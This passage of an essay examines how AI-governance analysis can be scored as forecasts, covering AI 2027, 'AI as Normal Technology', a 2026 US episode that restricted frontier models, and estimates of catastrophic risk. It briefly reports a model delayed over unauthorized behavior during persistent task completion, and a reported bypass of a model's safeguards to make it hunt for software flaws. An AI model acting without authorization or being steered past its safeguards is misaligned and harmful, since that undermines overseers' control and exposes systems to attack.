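| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

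The forecasters predicted test scores well but did poorly on questions about the wider world, where they had less data to extrapolate from. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, though only 58% did for revenue. That is good calibration for such an uncertain subject, but only a little over a third of the respondents gave usable ranges.

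Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI stopped rating that danger.

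The team behind AI 2027 did well against other forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, out of 413 people, Thomas Larsen came 16th, Kokotajlo 41st, and their colleague Jonas Vollmer 10th. Lifland chose the scoring method and judged how the questions turned out, so he kept his place on the leaderboard anonymous. These ranks are better evidence of forecasting skill than any grade for the scenario, because everyone answered the same questions.

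### What "AI as Normal Technology" rules out

In the same month as AI 2027, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known opposing account, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because organizations adopt new tools slowly, however fast the tools improve. They also distrust probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy, and they attached few dates to their claims.

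Narayanan and Kapoor's account and AI 2027 imply much the same economy at the end of 2026. Todd observes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But in AI 2027, industry doesn't begin to transform until 2028, so the observation hardly favors either side. Test scores don't distinguish the two accounts well either, because someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think they will change little outside the laboratory. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the five tests as those who expected it later. Members of both camps agreed in a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025 that most existing tests would probably soon be too easy, and that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI arrived.

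Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Events could contradict both predictions, but neither has a deadline or a threshold for "meaningfully". AI systems and professionals nearly tied in the Metaculus tournament of early 2026, which fits the first prediction so far, though that tournament covered more than geopolitics. A clear AI lead in the next tournaments would be strong evidence against it.

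The camps disagree most about what happens after AI automates programming. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from that point to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. To separate the camps, a question could ask whether AI will surpass the best humans at every cognitive task within two years of the day an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. Suppose the AI 2027 camp gave this 60% and the other camp 5%. A reader who began undecided should move to 92% confidence in the faster account if the answer is yes, and to 30% if it is no. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the starting point was mid-2028, so on that timetable the question could not resolve to no before 2030.

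## Which kinds of AI governance analysis gain or lose as forecasts

AI 2027 and its critics disagree mostly about how fast AI will change the world. Much writing on AI governance concerns narrower questions, such as whether a law will pass, whether companies will cut corners on safety, or whether a rule is constitutional. Some claims about these questions are easy to restate as probabilities with deadlines, but others lose most of their content when restated that way.

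Four tests help show which kinds of analysis gain or lose as forecasts. The claim must match something observable, so that the answer to the forecast question is evidence about the claim. The answer must arrive while someone can still use it. There must be enough similar cases to distinguish skill from luck. The probability should be able to change someone's decision. The table applies these tests to six common kinds of analysis.

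| Kind of analysis | Matching observable | Settles in time | Enough cases | Could change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated legal events | Yes | Yes | Few in Congress, many in the states | Often |
| Company behavior | Yes, except for motives | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Mechanisms, such as racing | Only indirect signs | Slowly | Few | Sometimes |
| Effects of a policy | Only with a comparison | Slowly | Few | Yes, if reliable |
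| Legal and normative interpretation | Only court rulings | Sometimes | Few | Seldom |
| Levels of catastrophic risk | Yes, but too late | No | None | Near a threshold |

### Laws and deadlines

Analysis of legal events that can be tied to a date gains the most from being stated as a forecast. For example, Bullock said that a moratorium on state AI laws seemed unlikely to get into the defense bill. Bullock could have given a percentage without losing anything, and it would have helped any company deciding how much to spend on complying with state law.

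Even a question about a legal deadline can leave part of an analyst's claim untested. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose its main obligations on high-risk AI systems on August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027. An analyst who had written that Europe was retreating from AI regulation would have scored well on a question about that deadline. But the amending law also tightened the rules by adding two prohibitions, which that question would not have covered.

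Few public forecasts exist on such events, and most correctly predicted that nothing would happen. Typical examples are the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd's 1% for a binding federal AI law and Good Judgment Open's 3% for the 2025 moratorium. In Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the US would limit foreigners' access to generative AI services before 2026, and it appears not to have done so. Always answering 0% would have scored better than all three crowds, so we can't tell from this record whether the crowds would have recognized a law that was going to pass.

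Less than six months after the Metaculus question expired, the US government did block foreigners' access to two AI models. The 1.9% was a good forecast for the period it covered. An analyst who had argued in 2023 that Washington would sooner or later treat access to AI as an export would also have been right, but would have gotten no credit because the block came after the deadline.

State legislatures could provide a better test, because they consider hundreds of AI bills a year and pass some of them. There seems to be no published scorecard for forecasts of those bills or of the European delay. The Manifold question on federal preemption, which has traded at 24% and 38%, stays open until January 3, 2027.

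### What companies do

Companies release models often and in public, so forecasters get many cases. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The earlier example of two columnists required only 196 shared questions, though releases by just four companies are not independent of each other. A forecaster could start from the share of past models that reached Europe late and adjust it for the company and the product.

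A forecast question about what an AI company will do leaves out why the company does it. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A question about whether OpenAI would delay a model would resolve as yes whether the company acted on its researchers' concerns or wanted to look responsible before the meeting. The motive may not matter to an investor, but it is the main concern for someone who wants to know whether AI companies can restrain themselves.

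### Three questions about one licensing system

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

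Events soon made that sentence look doubtful. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes them. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from foreigners, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the ban on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. On June 26, while the ban was in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

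Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, drew a structural conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." He cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8. He returned to the subject that October in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare (Conner 2026).

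Suppose someone had wanted to test that conclusion with the question "Will the US license frontier models by the end of 2026?" The question writer could have meant at least three things:

- **Formal version:** Congress passes a law, or an agency publishes a final rule, that requires government permission before a company releases a frontier model.
- **Legal-order version:** a federal agency legally orders a US company to withhold, withdraw or restrict a frontier model on security grounds.
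- **Practice version:** at least two US companies each keep a frontier model off the general market until the government agrees to its release, whether or not the law requires it.

| Version | Fable 5 ban | GPT-5.6 limits | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Doesn't count | Don't count | Heading for no |
| Legal order | Counts | Don't count | Yes, since June 12 |
| Practice | Counts | Count | Yes, since July 8 |

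The choice of version can reverse a ranking. Suppose an analyst wrote in early June that the US was moving toward licensing, and readers took this to mean an 80% probability. Suppose they took a skeptic to mean 20%. On the formal version, the analyst is on course for a Brier score of 0.64 and the skeptic for 0.04. On the practice version, the scores are reversed.

Conner's claim is closest to the practice version. The formal version tests whether Congress or an agency would write licensing into law, but he complains that the president achieved the same result without a law. The legal-order version would count a single emergency ban, which is not a licensing system, and would leave out GPT-5.6, where a request was enough. Its answer also depends on small changes in wording. If it covered only unreleased models, the answer would still be no, because Fable 5 had been available for three days.

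The practice version still leaves out coercion, since a company might cooperate willingly. There is some evidence of pressure. Axios reported that officials first asked Anthropic to hold back its models and turned to export controls when that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". Conner infers that the ban on Anthropic's models worked as a threat to everyone else. This is plausible, but a company might also welcome a government review because the government would then share the blame if something went wrong. The most informative event would be a company refusing a request, because Conner's account would be seriously weakened if the company faced no consequences.

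Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) grades a similar claim that its own author made in early June. The claim was that the order set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the paper says, "This analysis has proven correct." The outcome fits the prediction well, but the explanation fits less well because the ban on Fable 5 rested on export controls, not on the order. The framework that the order called for was still unfinished when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government might have used export controls in this way even if Trump had never signed the order.

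### Why question writers prefer formal acts

Manifold users wrote real questions much like these three after the June 12 ban. *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* requires a statute or a final rule, excludes the ban by name, and stood at 35%. An automated trader that bet on no commented that the exclusions covered the most likely events. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* requires a legal obligation, excludes informal requests, and stood at 40%. *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* counts any delay under US government pressure, and stood at 20% before OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6. Under the creator's stated terms, the limited launch should count as a yes, which would give the 20% forecast a Brier score of 0.64.

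The prices are hard to reconcile. Most legal orders against an OpenAI model would also count as delays or withdrawals under pressure, so the 40% for orders is consistent with the 20% for delays or withdrawals only if traders expected many of the orders to target xAI or to come from other governments. All three markets were tiny, and thin trading more likely explains the mismatch.

Questions on other sites also favor formal acts. A Metaculus question for 2026, copied on Manifold as *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, stood at 37% in January. It resolves yes only if a law or executive order imposes a safety requirement on developers. The June order is voluntary, and the export-control ban was neither a law nor an executive order. The rules for a Polymarket contract, reproduced on the site Orrery, count a model's removal only if a formal US government action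 caused it.

Question writers have good reason to ask about laws rather than informal pressure, because laws are easier to verify. But this biases scores against analysts of informal power. If a government gives orders in private phone calls instead of passing laws, the analysts who understand it best get the worst scores, because most questions about what it will do resolve as no.

Counting cases would reduce the bias. Forecasters could estimate what share of the next ten frontier models US companies will hold back until the government agrees. Suppose companies have a 90% chance of holding back each model if a licensing system exists in practice, and a 50% chance if officials intervene only occasionally. If companies held back three models in a row, the odds in favor of a system would be multiplied by 1.8³, or about 5.8, which would raise a probability of 50% to 85%.

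Secrecy makes scoring difficult. Under the June order, a classified test determines which models the framework covers, and the administration has not published the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, describes the group's lawsuit to get information about it. Until the rules are published, a scorer would have to rely on leaks and company statements, and a company that had quietly agreed to delay a release would look the same as one that had chosen its own date.

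### What the expert panel expected

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts. Panelists forecast when authorities in the US, Britain or the EU would limit a system's "initial public release" because of safety concerns. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave it a 50% chance by 2030.

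The panel answered between May 19 and June 10. Trump's order appeared during that period, and the ban on Fable 5 came after all the answers were in. The institute decided that the ban did not count because Anthropic had already released the model. It said it would watch whether the government's handling of GPT-5.6 met the criteria. The question was about governments restricting a release, so a request that a company accepts is a borderline case.

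The median expert did not expect anything so soon. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year and the chance is constant over time, 25% over about two and a half years implies only about 6% for the rest of 2026. The panelists' written reasons look more accurate than that number. Those who expected a late date argued that companies would hold back voluntarily, so governments wouldn't need to act, and that governments usually regulate a product's use, not its publication. Within three weeks, the US had restricted a product already in use, and OpenAI had agreed to hold back. These panelists underestimated how quickly the intervention would come but described its form fairly well, which a scorer who kept only the dates would miss.

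### Racing and political capture

Claims about mechanisms rarely include dates. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes that market incentives and geopolitical rivalry encourage "superficial shortcuts". To test this, a question writer could track how many days each company spends on safety tests before a release, and whether the number falls after a rival's launch. This would give the analyst a claim that can be proved wrong, but days of testing measure only one sort of shortcut, and companies could test for the same number of days but less carefully.

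OpenAI's September delay is a small piece of evidence against a simple version of the racing theory. Suppose that theory gave such a delay a 10% chance, while a rival account, in which public and government pressure offset competition, gave it 30%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their confidence in simple racing to 25%. A defender could answer that a company loses little by waiting when its competitors are slowing down too, and Beaumont does describe a wider push in the industry to slow down. That answer is fair, but it changes the theory, because companies that slow down together are no longer racing in the original sense.

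The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". The ban on Anthropic's models was an early test of that warning, because the company had been fighting with the Defense Department since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials had acted on safety concerns or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos, quoted by Winnipeg Free Press, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found only risks that other public models also pose, which favors the political explanation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from OpenAI's restricted launch that Washington had not singled out Anthropic.

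Companies in disfavor should wait longest if officials use approvals to punish critics, but the wait should depend on what the model can do if officials care about security. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and approval of GPT-5.6 took 12 days. That difference is consistent with the political explanation, but two models with different abilities and safeguards are too few to show which explanation is right, though twenty might be enough. The word "inevitably" also covers future administrations, so this administration's record could not confirm the whole claim.

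The expert panel tried to quantify a mechanism of this kind. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Panelists who expected more backsliding reasoned that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast reflects how much they believe in that mechanism but doesn't isolate it, because a democracy can also fail through a coup or an economic collapse unrelated to AI.

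### What a policy would do

Officials most want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, but forecasts of a policy's effects are among the hardest to score. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) judged that the June restrictions threatened to slow US innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling competing models. The obvious way to score this is to measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models a year later. If the gap shrank from seven months to four, either the restrictions or better Chinese engineering might be the cause. If it grew, Stratfor could reply that it would have grown more without the restrictions.

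A conditional forecast doesn't remove the difficulty, for the same reason that one misled the official deciding whether to send peacekeepers. Governments tend to restrict AI when models look dangerous, and models probably look dangerous when companies are innovating quickly. Innovation could therefore be fast after restrictions even if the restrictions had slowed it down.

Comparing releases of the same product across regions is more promising. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines how far regulation explains why companies released models later in Europe or not at all. When a company sells the same model in several places, differences in engineering can't explain the gap, although differences in expected sales still could. An analyst who thinks European rules hold back innovation could forecast how many days after its American launch each new model will reach the EU. These forecasts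 would resolve within months, and there would be many of them. They would not show whether Europeans lost anything important by waiting, or whether the rules protected them from harm.

### Legal and moral argument

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, should have free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. A forecaster could put a 30% chance on the Supreme Court ruling that they do by 2030. That forecast would be useful to a company planning to publish its weights, but it isn't an evaluation of Vagle's recommendation, which would be just as sound or unsound if the Court never took a case.

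Legal arguments sometimes contain predictions. On June 8, four days before the ban on Fable 5, an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute behind it. It predicted that any attempt "would be immediately frustrated by the courts". The prediction applied only to permits "without plausible statutory backing". When the government took a model off the market, the Commerce Department relied on existing export-control law, so the removal doesn't by itself show that the prediction was wrong. Scorers can't tell whether the condition was met without first deciding whether that law plausibly covers a chatbot, and that is the legal argument the forecast was supposed to test.

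Moral judgments lose even more as forecasts. Transformer called the June ban the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Someone could score a forecast of whether later approvals will follow published standards, but no outcome would show how bad arbitrary power is. Readers can judge this kind of writing better by checking its reasoning than by waiting for an outcome.

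### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of catastrophic risk are already numerical. The Forecasting Research Institute counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares an expert panel's forecasts with those of four leading AI models asked a similar question.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median expert | Median of four AI models |
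|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

For 2050, the individual models' estimates range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. These estimates describe different events, but that can't explain most of the spread, since extinction should be less likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

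Scoring will never settle whether the experts' 2% or the AI models' 6% is the better estimate. If there is no catastrophe by 2050, the experts will have a Brier score of 0.0004 and the models 0.0036, a small difference on a single question that won't be known for 24 years. The institute notes in the models' favor that one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence about short-range questions, but in the institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

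A forecast about a smaller disaster could be resolved sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. This is a proper forecast with a usable date, but one accident with an AI-controlled vehicle could kill 50 people, and it is unclear what that would reveal about risks to a tenth of humanity.

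A difference between forecasts matters for a policy decision when the break-even risk lies between them. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk by 2050. It is worth adopting if it costs less than a tenth of the risk multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe. If it costs 0.05% of that loss, the break-even risk is 0.5%, and everyone in the table who gave an estimate for 2050 should support it. If it costs 0.3%, the break-even risk is 3%. The precaution is then worth adopting at the AI models' estimate of 6% but not at the experts' 2%, and nobody can check beforehand which estimate is more accurate.

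### Tetlock, Narayanan and Kapoor

The case for stating analysis as forecasts also holds for subjects other than catastrophes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report that launched the panel, noted that few people had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI, despite clashing narratives about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarizes an essay in which Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, set the goal of replacing "overconfident proclamations" with precise predictions that matter for policy.

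In the same survey, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of fifteen problems, or 33%. An expert who had written only that progress would be steady could have claimed to be right. Because the forecasts were percentages, it was clear almost at once that the median was a serious underestimate, although the size of the error is uncertain with so few problems.

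Narayanan and Kapoor have made the best-known case against using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy. They argue that a trustworthy probability needs either many similar past cases, as insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroid strikes. Human extinction by AI has neither, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and such events are too rare for a track record to show whose judgment is good. In their view, putting a percentage on such a judgment makes a guess look like a measurement, and governments should not restrict people's freedom on that basis. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of futures, such as stronger defenses against cyberattacks.

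Narayanan also helped write the panel's launch report, as did Tetlock. This is consistent with his criticism of catastrophe estimates, because the panel's questions are mostly about test scores, investment, jobs and laws, where past data exist and outcomes are known within a few years.

On rare catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the evidence, and the spread of estimates from 2% to 25% supports them. Their conclusion is harder to accept in full, because an official who refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, and any decision implies that the risk is above or below some level. Even defenses that help in every future compete with other programs for money. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range of estimates alongside the break-even risk, so people can see whether the decision depends on which estimate they use.

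The difference between scenarios may be more informative than the probabilities themselves. The panel's median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. That fivefold difference is no easier to score, but it ties the risk to the pace of AI progress, which officials can watch. The experts have also said in advance how much more they would worry if progress turns out to be rapid.

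### Whether officials use the numbers

Forecasters have often hoped to influence policy, but there is little evidence that they have. Aldred wrote up a workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to support US policymakers. The hope expressed in the report that later workshops will be "even more directly useful for policy decisions" is not evidence that this one influenced policy. US intelligence agencies closed their classified prediction market in 2020, even though a study by Stastny and Lehner found its prices more accurate than the agencies' own written reports.

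Forecasts can be useful even when they mainly show how uncertain the forecasters are. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to estimate how likely the government was to lead a project to build advanced AI. Participants looked at comparable past innovations, discussed them and gave estimates, which the organizers combined. The ranges were so wide that the paper recommends preparing for both a government project and purely private development. An analyst could have given the same advice without percentages, but the workshop gave policy groups a better reason to follow it than one person's sense that the future is uncertain.

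The largest US intervention so far seems to have been a response to a demonstration, though officials may have had forecasts that they never mentioned. Amazon reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model search for software flaws, and the government issued its ban within three days of the release. Test results will also determine which models the June order covers. Forecasters could help those officials by predicting when a model will reach a given score on a public test of hacking skill. That question has an observable outcome, resolves quickly and bears on a decision the government already has to make.

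Nobody seems to have measured whether AI forecasts change officials' choices. Researchers could find out by giving some congressional offices a written analysis of a bill and others the same analysis with probabilities attached, then comparing what the offices recommend.
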